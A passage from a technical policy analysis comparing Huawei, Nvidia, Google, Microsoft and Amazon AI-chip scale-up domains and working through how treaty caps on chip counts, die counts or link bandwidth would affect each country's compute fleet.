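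A sixfold increase from 64 to 384 chips makes the B200 group only 1.6 times as fast, the 910C group 1.7 times and the 950DT group 2.8 times. The 950DT group gains the most because Huawei has paired a slow chip with a fast link. Communication takes as long as computing at about 50 B200s, 63 910Cs or 212 950DTs. Weak chips can therefore make good use of a larger domain, but only if their links are fast. About 380 950DTs could match 72 B200s, which take 1.0 millisecond, but no number of 910Cs could, because their link alone takes 1.3 milliseconds.

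Real systems do better than this because they compute and communicate at the same time. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the total time as the longest of computing, memory access and communication, plus whatever the software fails to overlap. If the overlap were perfect, adding chips would stop helping once communication took longer than computing. According to the paper, Nvidia's Rubin chip computes 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor at 8-bit precision, but its links are only 1.67 times as fast. A group of Rubin chips would therefore reach that point with about half as many chips as a group of its predecessors.

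The waiting term also grows with the size of the group. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) timed about 300,000 exchanges during the training of four models on groups of four to eight Nvidia chips. Identical chips with identical work reached the same exchange hundreds or thousands of microseconds apart, and the early ones waited for the last. The waiting took up nearly 40% of tensor communication time in an eight-chip domain. Most of the difference in arrival times came from small variations in how long each chip took to do the same matrix multiplication.

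The chance that at least one chip is late rises with the number of chips, and faster links do not reduce it. In simulations based on their measurements, Devraj and colleagues found that going from 72 to 144 chips added as much communication time as doubling each chip's bandwidth removed. When they divided a fixed amount of switch capacity among chips, the best design had up to 42% fewer chips, each with 1.7 times the bandwidth, than a model without waiting for late chips would suggest. If Ascends vary in the same way, Huawei's systems are more exposed to this waiting than Nvidia's because they rely on many chips.

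Linking more chips can also reduce the total work done, even though each batch finishes sooner. In the table, 910Cs in six separate groups of 64 finish six batches every 2.6 milliseconds, while a single group of 384 finishes one every 1.6 milliseconds, so the separate groups do about 3.5 times as much work in the same time. An operator would choose the single large group only if the model did not fit in a smaller one, if users needed answers quickly, or if there were too few batches to keep all six groups busy.

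A large domain can still help when every job is small, because the operator has more ways to fit the jobs in. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper simulated this with demand patterns from the company's data centres. When jobs needed about ten tightly linked chips on average, a 384-chip domain kept more than 94% of its chips allocated, compared with just under 91% for a 224-chip domain.

### How many chips the model needs for memory

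Training usually stores about 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each, and the other 12 hold a high-precision copy of the parameter and two running averages that guide its updates. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 terabytes, the combined memory of about 111 Ascend 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each or 56 B300s with 288 gigabytes each.

By this measure Huawei needs twice as many chips as Nvidia, although it needs 6.75 times as many to match Nvidia's 4-bit compute. The version of the 950DT in Huawei's current cabinets has only 96 gigabytes of memory, so Huawei would need 167 of them, three times as many chips as Nvidia. The compute ratio also depends on precision. At 16 bits, which is common in training, a B200 is about 4.6 times as fast as a 950DT.

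Xu and colleagues calculated how many chips are needed to train Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that 80% of each chip's memory is usable. Holding the model in memory during training takes at least 64 Ascend 910Cs or 45 B200s. Finishing the training in 60 days takes 23,438 910Cs or 8,125 B200s. Compute therefore determines the size of the cluster, which is well over a hundred times the minimum needed for memory.

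A model can be split across several domains, because pipeline parallelism can put successive layers in different ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs 10.7 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, about 17 times the memory of one of the eight-chip Nvidia servers on which DeepSeek trained it.

Developers can also move some of the data to the cheaper memory attached to a server's ordinary processors. *TRANSIT* (2026) tested this with eight Nvidia chips doing work that would otherwise have needed 16. On a slow network of 100 gigabits per second, each of the eight chips sustained 161 trillion operations per second, compared with 112 trillion for each chip in the group of 16. The smaller group lost time fetching data from the processors' memory but saved more time by communicating less. It was still slower overall because it had half as many chips.

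### Training

Published training runs use expert groups that would fit inside one Nvidia rack. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 chips. Sul and colleagues describe training at the software company Cursor with 32 chips per expert group, although the racks held 72. Huawei also used 32 chips per group in its largest published example.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's Pangu team trained a model of 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The team simulated about 10,000 ways to design the model for the Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. The best design split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 32 chips. Wider expert groups would have saved memory on each chip, but the team found that a very wide group slowed training by adding communication. Links between servers were much slower than links inside them, which suggests that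 the run did not use a large domain like the CloudMatrix384.

The team measured its progress by utilisation, the share of the chips' peak performance that goes into arithmetic the model requires. Software changes raised it from 18.9% to 30.0%. The team rearranged the expert traffic so that most of it stayed inside servers, and overlapped 95% of all communication with computing. Scheduling communication in this way made training about 11% faster. Reducing the load on the ordinary processors that issue instructions to the Ascends made it another 16% faster. Better communication, which the team achieved without enlarging the domain, accounted for only part of the gain.

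*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), which describes a smaller Huawei model, reports that the team reduced the degree of expert parallelism from four to two because memory allowed it. The team would have had no reason to make the groups smaller if wide groups were valuable in themselves.

Sul and colleagues tested this more directly by timing single expert layers on an Nvidia rack, with the experts spread over either 16 or 64 chips and the same number of tokens per chip. They used the layer shapes of four models at three batch sizes. At the smallest batch size, using 64 chips instead of 16 cut the combined time of the forward and backward passes by 26% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but increased it by 22% for GLM-5.2. Most of the other differences were within about 12% in either direction. Spreading the experts over four times as many chips had no consistent benefit, even with fast links throughout.

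A small domain does more harm when the expert group no longer fits inside it. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) modelled a GPT-4-type mixture-of-experts system on 8,192 chips and varied the domain from 8 to 1,024 chips. Performance improved greatly once all the expert traffic could stay inside the domain. With small domains, doubling the speed of the slow network from 100 to 200 GB/s changed performance by about 30%. These results are modelled, but they fit the measurements. A domain has to be as large as the expert group, and further growth helps much less.

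Huawei's forecasts for larger domains show diminishing returns in training. Xu, the company's rotating chairman, said in 2025 that the largest announced version of the Atlas 960 would train on 15.9 million tokens per second, compared with 4.91 million for the largest Atlas 950. Training throughput would therefore be 3.2 times as high, with 3.75 times the peak performance. He forecast that inference throughput would rise 4.1 times. Huawei has not yet put either version on sale.

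Developers can also design models to suit a small domain. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) studied how many of a model's parameters should be active for each token. In theory, the best design left as many parameters idle as possible. But with five days to train on four servers of Nvidia B200s, that design ran so inefficiently that one with fewer idle parameters was predicted to perform better. Tests that run a fixed model on a smaller domain therefore overstate the long-term loss, because developers would change the model. They would still lose something, because they could not use the design that was best in theory.

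### DeepSeek's failed run on Ascend

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI presents the failure as a problem with CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascends, which is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

The size of the domain is an unlikely cause. DeepSeek had already trained V3 on eight-chip Nvidia servers, and Huawei's Pangu team trained a slightly larger model on Ascend chips with expert groups of 32. The Pangu team had an advantage over DeepSeek because it worked for the company that makes both the chips and the software. Epoch AI's account does not rule out unreliable chips or links, but a larger domain would have added more of both.

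Software can matter more than any likely change in domain size. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, at a similar speed for each user.

### Long-context inference

When a model answers users, it keeps intermediate results for every token of the conversation in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. Llama 3.1 405B stores about half a megabyte per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 66 gigabytes, roughly half the memory of an Ascend 910C. Newer models such as DeepSeek's compress the cache heavily.

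One long conversation therefore needs only a few chips, and an operator can send different users to different groups. But each group needs its own copy of the model, which leaves less memory for conversations. The table shows the share of conversation memory lost when an operator splits 384 chips into six groups of 64, assuming 80% of each chip's memory is usable.

| Model and storage | Size of one copy | Loss with Ascend 910Cs | Loss with B200s |
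|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, one byte per parameter | 0.67 TB | 9% | 6% |
| Kimi K3, one byte per parameter | 2.8 TB | 38% | 27% |
| Kimi K3, two bytes per parameter | 5.6 TB | 83% | 56% |

The loss grows from small to severe as the model takes up more of the domain's memory. It is larger for the 910C because each chip has less memory. An operator could avoid the extra copies by placing successive layers of the model in different groups of chips. The whole system would then share one copy, but only 64 chips at a time would work on a given token, so each user would wait longer.

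A large domain also lets chips quickly read conversations stored by other chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 paper tested a shared cache in the memory of 32 servers. When 90% of the text in new prompts repeated earlier text, the system processed them 2.28 times as fast as without the cache. Loading the stored data over the fast network gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of loading it over the ordinary data-centre network. The prompts were only about 4,000 tokens long, so the test does not show how the benefit changes with very long contexts.

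Reading a new prompt does not need a large group of chips. In the same test, Huawei used groups of 16 for that stage and one group of 160 for generating text.

### Wide expert parallelism

The 160-chip group uses wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts over so many chips that each holds only one or a few. Each of the group's 320 dies held one expert of DeepSeek-R1. The model would fit in the memory of seven 910Cs, so Huawei spread it over 160 for speed.

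To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and with many users at once they read nearly all of them. If a model takes up M bytes and each of n chips reads b bytes per second, this takes at least M ÷ (n × b) seconds. For Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, that minimum is 10.9 milliseconds on 64 Ascend 950DTs, 5.5 on 64 B300s and 1.8 on 384 950DTs. If users must receive a token every 50 milliseconds, any of these is acceptable. If the limit is 15 milliseconds, the 64 950DTs have at most about four left for everything else.

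Each token's data take up only 7.5 kilobytes on the way to an expert and 14 on the way back, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Epoch AI therefore thinks slower links would be less of a handicap for Huawei in this kind of communication. On the CloudMatrix384, sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results took 234 microseconds with eight dies and 301 with 256, an increase of 29% for a group 32 times as large.

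DeepSeek's software does the same job on Nvidia H800s, which sit in domains of eight chips, so most of the traffic has to cross the slow network. With 256 chips, it took 554 microseconds, nearly twice as long as on Huawei's system. Huawei's paper also compares how many tokens each chip generates. SGLang, in the table, is an open-source serving program. The last column is based on assumed memory bandwidths of 3.2 TB/s for the 910C and 3.35 TB/s for the Nvidia chips.

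| System serving DeepSeek-R1 | Chips per domain | Tokens per second per chip | Per trillion 8-bit operations | Per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| DeepSeek on H800, in service | 8 | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |
| DeepSeek on H800, test profile | 8 | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |
| SGLang on H100 | 8 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |

Huawei emphasises output per unit of compute, where its system leads by 10% to 39%. But generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has more bandwidth per unit of compute. Per unit of memory bandwidth, Huawei's system ranks third of the four. Batch sizes and response times also differ somewhat, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of domain size. It still shows that wide expert parallelism can work well across domains of only eight chips.

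It works because software hides much of the delay. Alternating between two half-batches raised output by 6% to 9% on the CloudMatrix384, while SGLang's developers reported 35% on H100s, where there was more delay to hide. Huawei's timings allow a rough estimate of the effect of the delay that software doesn't hide. Its system spends about 600 microseconds on the expert half of each layer. If communication took as long as on the H800s, that would rise to about 850 microseconds and output would fall by some 30%. Huawei could recover part of this by assigning more of each chip's processing cores to the expert work, while a slower network than the H800's would increase the loss.

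Tight limits on the time per token leave less room for such remedies. When Huawei lowered the limit from 50 milliseconds to 15, it had to cut the batch from 96 users per chip to 8, and output fell from 1,943 tokens per second per chip to 538. With so few users, the chips have less computing to do while data moves between them.

A small domain is therefore the biggest handicap when an operator wants fast answers from a very large model. Training can keep its expert groups within a few dozen chips, and long conversations can spread over several domains if users accept some delay. Fast answers require many chips working on the same token at once, and pipelines or extra copies of the model cannot substitute for this.

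Weak chips lose more from a small domain than strong chips do, but the difference is smaller than the gap in computing power. Huawei's 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and between a third and half of its memory, so Huawei needs two to three times as many chips in a domain to serve the same model at the same speed. It would need 6.75 times as many only if 4-bit computing were the bottleneck, which can happen when the system reads long prompts. Huawei's own tests handled that stage in groups of 16.

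## What a chip-count cap does to each fleet

A count cap lets an owner keep all of its chips but limits how many may share a domain. A company has to change something only if the domains it already builds contain more chips than the permitted number, N.

### The three ranges

A domain of n chips may keep either n or N of them, whichever is smaller. If each chip has a peak performance of q, the domain's permitted compute is

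min(n, N) × q.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips of 2.28 H100-equivalents each. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has 384 chips of 0.79.

A cap of 384 or more binds on neither system. Huawei's domain keeps its 303 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's keeps its 164.

A cap of 72 to 383 chips binds only Huawei. Nvidia's domain stays at 164 H100-equivalents, while Huawei's loses 0.79 H100-equivalents for each chip removed. The two domains have equal computing power at a cap of about 208 chips. At a cap of 72, Huawei's domain has 57 H100-equivalents, about a third of Nvidia's.

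A cap below 72 binds on both, and N drops out of the ratio between them:

(N × q<sub>Huawei</sub>) ÷ (N × q<sub>Nvidia</sub>) = 0.79 ÷ 2.28 = 0.35.

Huawei's largest group has 35% of the compute of Nvidia's whether the cap is 64 chips or 16.

Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's therefore changes only as the cap falls from 384 chips to 72, dropping from 1.8 times Nvidia's to 0.35 times. A cap of exactly 72 is the worst outcome for Huawei relative to Nvidia, because Huawei takes its full relative loss while Nvidia loses nothing. A lower cap would cut both companies' peak compute by the same proportion, although in practice weak chips suffer somewhat more from a small domain.

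The 35% figure applies to only one pair of chips. Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the peak performance of the Ascend 950, so under a low cap, a group of 950s would have about 6% of the compute of an equally large group of Rubins.

### Four caps worked through

To compare chips, Epoch AI divides each one's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. It uses 16-bit figures for the Ascend 910C, which has no native 8-bit floating-point mode. By this method, the Ascend 950 rates about 0.5 H100-equivalents. The Ascend 960 rates about 1.0, based on TechNode's figure of 8,000 PFLOPS at 8 bits for 4,096 chips. Rubin rates 8.8 and Rubin Ultra 9.6, if both run half as fast at 8 bits as at 4 bits.

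In the table, the first number under each cap is how many chips would have to leave the domain. The second is how many H100-equivalents would remain in the largest permitted group.

| System | Chips | H100-equivalents, no cap | Cap of 64 | Cap of 128 | Cap of 512 | Cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 164 | 8 / 146 | 0 / 164 | 0 / 164 | 0 / 164 |
| Nvidia Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 637 | 8 / 566 | 0 / 637 | 0 / 637 | 0 / 637 |
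| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 (2028) | 576 | 5,530 | 512 / 614 | 448 / 1,229 | 64 / 4,916 | 0 / 5,530 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 303 | 320 / 50 | 256 / 101 | 0 / 303 | 0 / 303 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as sold | 1,024 | 512 | 960 / 32 | 896 / 64 | 512 / 256 | 0 / 512 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, as announced | 8,192 | 4,096 | 8,128 / 32 | 8,064 / 64 | 7,680 / 256 | 4,096 / 2,048 |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,032 / 64 | 3,968 / 128 | 3,584 / 512 | 0 / 4,096 |

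The chips that leave can still work in other groups, usually at little cost except when a very large model has to answer quickly.

A cap of 64 chips would affect every system in the table, but Huawei's far more than Nvidia's. Nvidia's 72-chip racks would lose 11% of their chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix384 would lose 83% and the version of the Atlas 950 now on sale would lose 94%. A cap of 128 would allow the 72-chip racks but neither of Huawei's current systems. A cap of 512 would also allow the CloudMatrix384, but the Atlas 950 now on sale would have to be split in half. A cap of 4,096 would affect only the 8,192-chip Atlas 950, which Huawei has not yet shown at full size.

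Under a low cap, Huawei's newer system, the Atlas 950, would provide less computing power than its older CloudMatrix384. Sixty-four chips from an Atlas 950 provide 32 H100-equivalents, compared with 50 for 64 chips from a CloudMatrix384. The Ascend 950's smaller dies make sense if Huawei can compensate by using more chips, which a count cap would prevent.

The figures for Nvidia at a cap of 64 are slightly too favorable. An owner could split a 72-chip rack into groups of 64 and 8, but a group of 8 would be little use for large models. Two groups of 36 would be more practical, and each would have 82 H100-equivalents, half of what the rack has now. Huawei's newer systems divide more neatly because each Atlas 950 cabinet already holds 64 chips.

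### American companies with large domains

Besides the Nvidia racks compared so far, the American fleet includes AI chips designed by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of these companies' domains of linked chips are much larger than Huawei's.

Google announced the eighth generation of its tensor processing units (TPUs) in April 2026. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, describe the TPU 8t for training, which comes in "superpods" of 9,600 chips, and the TPU 8i for inference, which comes in pods of up to 1,152. ServeTheHome, a hardware publication, describes the 9,600 chips as one scale-up domain. The 8t may not be in wide use yet, since Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, an undated product page, lists it as "coming soon". The previous generation, Ironwood, has domains of 9,216 chips, so the 8t's release date makes little difference to a count cap.

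Google can build such large domains because it doesn't give every pair of chips a fast path. The TPU 8t uses a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip connects to its neighbours and each row closes into a ring. Data for a distant chip pass through the chips in between. In a torus of 1,024 chips (8 × 8 × 16), the farthest chip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps away. The TPU 8i, whose work involves more traffic between arbitrary pairs of chips, uses a different layout that cuts the maximum to seven steps for the same number of chips.

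Google could argue that chips 16 steps apart in its torus don't really share a domain. If treaty drafters exempted the torus for this reason, they would have to consider exempting Huawei's layered network too, because chips at opposite ends of a full-size Atlas 950 also communicate through several shared links.

Splitting a TPU pod may be fairly easy. Epoch AI notes that Ironwood pods consist of 64-chip cubes, which Google joins through reconfigurable optical switches. Google could comply with a cap of 64 linked chips by setting the switches to separate a 9,216-chip pod into its 144 cubes. It could also rejoin the cubes by changing the settings back, so inspectors would have to seal the switches or monitor them continuously.

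Whether Microsoft's chips would comply with a cap depends on the definition of a domain. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a two-tier scale-up network of up to 6,144 chips, in which each tray holds four directly linked chips. Microsoft's engineers also use "scale up" for the whole network, but Lockwood, in *Maia 200*, treats only the links within a server as scale-up and those between servers as scale-out. Microsoft's domain has four chips and complies with any cap in the table if the direct links on a tray mark the boundary, but it has 6,144 and complies with none of them if the whole network counts.

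The next version of Maia, the Maia 300, may remove the boundary between scale-up and scale-out networks. It puts both kinds of traffic on a single Ethernet network, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Microsoft plans to deploy several gigawatts of Maia chips from 2027 and make them the main inference system for its own products. A count cap that relies on telling the two networks apart would have no obvious boundary to use in those data centres.

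Amazon's current domains are smaller than Huawei's, but they are growing quickly. Earlier systems had 64 chips, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now links up to 144 of its Trainium3 chips in one system, according to its *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), and says every chip can communicate with every other through a switched network. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reported from Amazon's annual conference that the next generation, Trainium4, will join up to 1,152 chips and should arrive in the second half of 2027. Those systems would have slightly more chips than the Atlas 950 now on sale.

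The next table applies the same four caps to American systems other than Nvidia's. It takes the TPU 8i's 8-bit speed to be half its 4-bit speed, the ratio Google gives for the 8t, and treats the whole Maia 200 network as one domain.

| System | Chips | H100-equivalents, no cap | Cap of 64 | Cap of 128 | Cap of 512 | Cap of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 30,600 | 9,536 / 204 | 9,472 / 407 | 9,088 / 1,630 | 5,504 / 13,000 |
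| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | 2,610 | 1,088 / 163 | 1,024 / 327 | 640 / 1,307 | 0 / 2,610 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 6,144 | 15,500 | 6,080 / 162 | 6,016 / 323 | 5,632 / 1,290 | 2,048 / 10,300 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 | 183 | 80 / 81 | 16 / 163 | 0 / 183 | 0 / 183 |

A smaller question is whether the cap would count installed or active chips. A TPU 8i pod holds up to 1,152 chips, but only 1,024 are active at a time, and the uncapped figure counts only those. A full pod would comply with a cap of 1,024 only if the treaty counted active chips. Huawei would also want spares excluded from the count, since systems with more chips have more failures.

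As a cap was lowered, it would restrict Google first, below 9,600 chips, and then Microsoft, below 6,144 if the whole Maia network counts. It would restrict the version of Huawei's Atlas 950 now on sale only below 1,024 chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 below 384. Amazon would follow below 144 and Nvidia's current racks below 72. Any cap that restricts a system Huawei sells today would therefore also restrict Google. A cap between 9,600 and 15,488 chips could restrict Huawei without restricting any American company, but only if Huawei builds the Atlas 960 at the full size it announced in 2025.

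The claim that a cap between 72 and 383 binds only Huawei is therefore true if Huawei is compared with Nvidia, but not if it is compared with the United States as a whole. An American company that runs only Nvidia racks could carry on as before, but Google would have to break up its pods. Amazon would be in between. A cap of 72 would force it to split each Trainium3 system, which divides evenly into two groups of 72, but it also relies heavily on Nvidia chips. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes Amazon as saying that it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia chips and plans to add two million more within two years.

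The amount of American compute in large domains could easily exceed China's. A TPU 8t superpod has about as much peak performance as 100 of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems, so ten superpods would match the thousand or so systems that Huawei has deployed. Gupta and Mugazambi say that one of Google's scale-out networks can join more than 134,000 TPU 8ts, or about 14 superpods, but they do not say how many superpods Google has installed.

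Including these companies changes which country has to split its systems. American companies would in some cases lose more chips per domain than Chinese ones, but each of their remaining groups would still have more compute. At a cap of 64 chips, the largest permitted group would have 204 H100-equivalents if built from TPU 8ts, 81 if built from Trainium3s, and 50 if built from Ascend 910Cs.

### What China's fleet consists of

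A cap affects only the part of China's fleet that sits in large domains. Epoch AI's production estimates give a rough idea of that part's size. Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. Epoch's figures for 2026 add another 430,000 910Cs and all of the 950s.

The table compares those numbers with the deployed 384-chip systems. It assumes 1,000 full systems, although Huawei reports more than 1,000 and some may hold fewer than 384 chips. It also assumes that a 910B is half as fast as a 910C because it has one compute die instead of two.

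| Huawei chips made from late 2024 to the end of 2026 | Number | H100-equivalents | Share of Ascend compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910Cs in 384-chip systems | 384,000 | 303,000 | 21% |
| Other 910Cs | 656,000 | 517,000 | 35% |
| 910Bs | 300,000 | 118,000 | 8% |
| 950PRs | 750,000 | 375,000 | 25% |
| 950DTs | 320,000 | 160,000 | 11% |

About a fifth of Huawei's recent compute is therefore in domains that a cap of 64 or 128 would certainly break up. The system count dates from September 2026, but the production estimates run to December, so some of the other 910Cs have probably gone into 384-chip systems since September. Others are in ordinary servers, such as the four-chip servers scientists have used for research on Ascends. Those servers would comply with any of the four caps.

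It is less clear how many 950s a cap would affect. Huawei designed the 950DT for the Atlas 950, but that system comes in cabinets of 64 chips, so a customer with a single cabinet would comply with a cap of 64. Xu said the 950PR would ship both as separate cards and in SuperPoD servers. If every 950DT and 950PR went into a domain of more than 64 chips, the share of Huawei's compute exposed to that cap would rise from 21% to 57%. A cap of 512 would not affect the CloudMatrix384s, so it would expose at most 36% of the compute, and probably much less.

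Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, also make AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute production. If that share held throughout the period, the other companies added about 370,000 H100-equivalents, and the 384-chip systems account for 16% of Chinese-made compute instead of 21%. Some of the other companies' chips are in large domains too. *China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud providers and model developers are moving towards supernodes, but does not give sizes or numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of Chinese memory supply to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, so its domestic competitors' designs will matter more to China's exposure to a cap.

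Nvidia chips are the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimates cover Huawei's production but not the foreign chips already in Chinese data centres or those still arriving. Epoch does say that Chinese laboratories use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Many of these chips are probably in small domains that a cap of 64 would not affect, like the eight-chip H800 servers on which DeepSeek trained V3. If China has one million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, the 384-chip systems make up about 11% of its total compute. If it has two million, the share is 8%. These totals are examples, not estimates, but they show that China's exposure to the cap shrinks as its reliance on Nvidia grows.

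A cap would therefore fall mostly on the newest part of China's domestic fleet. Many older servers and much of the Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies already have would be unaffected. This is a problem for China because the newest domestic servers are the part of its fleet that it can expand without American permission.

### More silicon in each package

A count cap also changes what companies have reason to build. If a package holds k compute dies and each die has performance d, the permitted compute of a domain is

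N × k × d.

The treaty fixes N and leaves k and d to the designers. Putting four dies in a package instead of two would double the compute of the largest permitted group without changing the number of chips.

Nvidia is well placed to do this because its manufacturer, TSMC, also leads in packaging. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 850 square millimetres in one exposure, an area called the reticle limit. Epoch AI reports that TSMC can fit 5.5 times that area of silicon in one package in 2026 and plans to reach 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. If compute dies kept the same share of the area, each package could hold about 2.5 times as much computing silicon in 2028 as in 2026, even without better transistors.

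Huawei could do the same by putting four Ascend 950 dies in each package, which would raise a 64-chip group from 32 H100-equivalents to 64. But larger packages are more likely to fail, and a failure wastes every good die inside. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work. If each compute die is equally likely to cause a failure, an 80% yield for two-die packages implies that each die succeeds about 89% of the time, so only 64% of four-die packages would work. Huawei would double the compute per counted chip but lose a fifth of its total output, which is already far below demand.

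China is still better placed to compete in packaging than in lithography. Epoch AI calls packaging a relative strength of Chinese industry, with decades of experience at firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. US export controls also don't cover many of the tools for bonding dies together. Most of Huawei's planned gains per chip already depend on larger dies or more dies per package, and a count cap would push it to rely on these methods even more. American companies can use the same methods, but they can move faster and have better dies.

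Huawei might also reconsider its small dies. Under a count cap, a company short of good silicon has to choose between more chips in total and better chips in each domain.

### Counting dies instead of packages

A treaty could close the packaging route by counting dies rather than packages. Nvidia has used both methods, and Epoch AI notes that it renamed its NVL144 rack the NVL72 in 2026. A cap of 128 "chips" would allow this rack if it counted the 72 packages but prohibit it if it counted the 144 dies.

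Counting each die as a chip would also raise the count for other systems. The Atlas 950 now on sale would count as 2,048 chips. Amazon's 144-chip system would count as 288, because each Trainium3 package holds two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*.

If negotiators counted dies instead of packages and doubled the cap, nothing would change for these systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 would still have 5.3 times as many dies as Nvidia's rack, and each Ascend die would still be much weaker than each Nvidia die. Counting dies therefore does not correct for chip quality. It would mainly affect future designs, because adding dies to a package would no longer get around the cap.

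A chip-count cap would give designers a reason to make each die larger. Nvidia could barely do this, because each of the two compute dies in a Blackwell chip is already at the reticle limit. Huawei's Ascend 950 dies are about half that size, but doubling them would cut the yield from about 35% to 12% at the defect density in Epoch AI's example. Huawei would then get about two thirds less working silicon from each wafer.

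A cap based on die counts would also have to specify which dies to include. Each TPU 8i has two dies for arithmetic and a third that speeds up communication, as Gupta and Mugazambi explain. Nvidia's Rubin has separate dies for input and output, and the memory of most AI chips consists of stacked dies. Counting only the dies that do the main arithmetic would avoid penalising a company for moving other functions onto separate dies.

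Stacked logic, which should reach Nvidia's chips in 2028 and Huawei's Ascends in 2030, is harder to count. If a two-layer stack counts as one die, Nvidia could gain up to twice the logic per counted die two years before Huawei. If it counts as two, neither company gains from stacking under the cap.

Inspectors would probably find packages easier to count than dies. They can see a package on a circuit board, but to count the dies inside they would need reliable design documents, or would have to X-ray or open samples. A cap on packages is therefore easier to verify than a cap on dies, but also easier to design around.

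Neither count covers the links between groups. An owner could split a domain into groups of the permitted size and connect them with a network almost as fast as the one inside each group. The groups would then count as separate under the treaty, even though they would still perform as one machine for many kinds of work.

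## What a bandwidth cap does to each fleet

A treaty could also limit the bandwidth of each chip's link, of all the links in a domain combined, or of the link between a domain and the outside. An equal limit per chip is mild for Huawei but an equal total per domain is harsh, because its newest chips have fast links relative to their computing power. An equal limit on the link between each domain and the outside gives both countries' training runs the same top speed, whatever chips they use.

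Link speeds below are for one direction unless marked otherwise, though companies usually advertise the sum of both. Nvidia's 1.8 TB/s for its Blackwell chips is 0.9 TB/s each way, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 2 TB/s for the Ascend 950 is probably 1.0 TB/s each way. A treaty would have to specify which figure it limits, or the parties could disagree about the cap by a factor of two.

### A limit on each chip

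The Ascend 950 has a slightly faster link than Nvidia's B300 and about a seventh of its computing power. The table lists the B300 at 3.4 H100-equivalents, on the assumption that it runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4 bits.

| Chip | Link (TB/s) | H100-equivalents | TB/s per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Ascend 950, as announced | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 960, as announced | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
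| Nvidia B300 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.8 | 8.8 | 0.20 |

If a treaty capped every chip's link speed at 0.4 TB/s, the speed of the older 910C, the Ascend 950 would lose 60% of its link speed and the B300 56%. The Ascend 950 would still have 0.8 TB/s per H100-equivalent of computing power, and the B300 would have 0.12. This ratio is 6.8 under any cap low enough to bind both chips, because their link speeds are then equal and the ratio depends only on their computing power (3.4 ÷ 0.5). If the B300 is rated at the B200's 16-bit figure of 2.28 H100-equivalents, the ratio is 4.6.

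Huawei's apparent large advantage may be smaller in practice, because Huawei needs more chips to do the same work, and spreading work over more chips can create more traffic. How much more depends on how engineers divide the model.

In tensor parallelism, the extra traffic cancels the advantage. To combine partial results of size S, each of n chips sends about

2 × S × (n − 1) ÷ n.

Each chip sends almost the same amount of data however large the group is, so a group with 4.6 times as many chips has 4.6 times as much total bandwidth but also about 4.6 times as much data to move.

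The next table applies this limit to the earlier example of half a layer of Llama 3.1 405B, using the same assumptions. The 950DT's link starts at 0.84 TB/s, the speed of the version on sale. The first three groups have equal numbers of chips, and the last three have equal computing power.

| Group | No cap (ms) | Cap of 0.4 TB/s per chip (ms) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 Ascend 910Cs | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0% |
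| 64 Ascend 950DTs | 2.7 | 3.4 | 25% |
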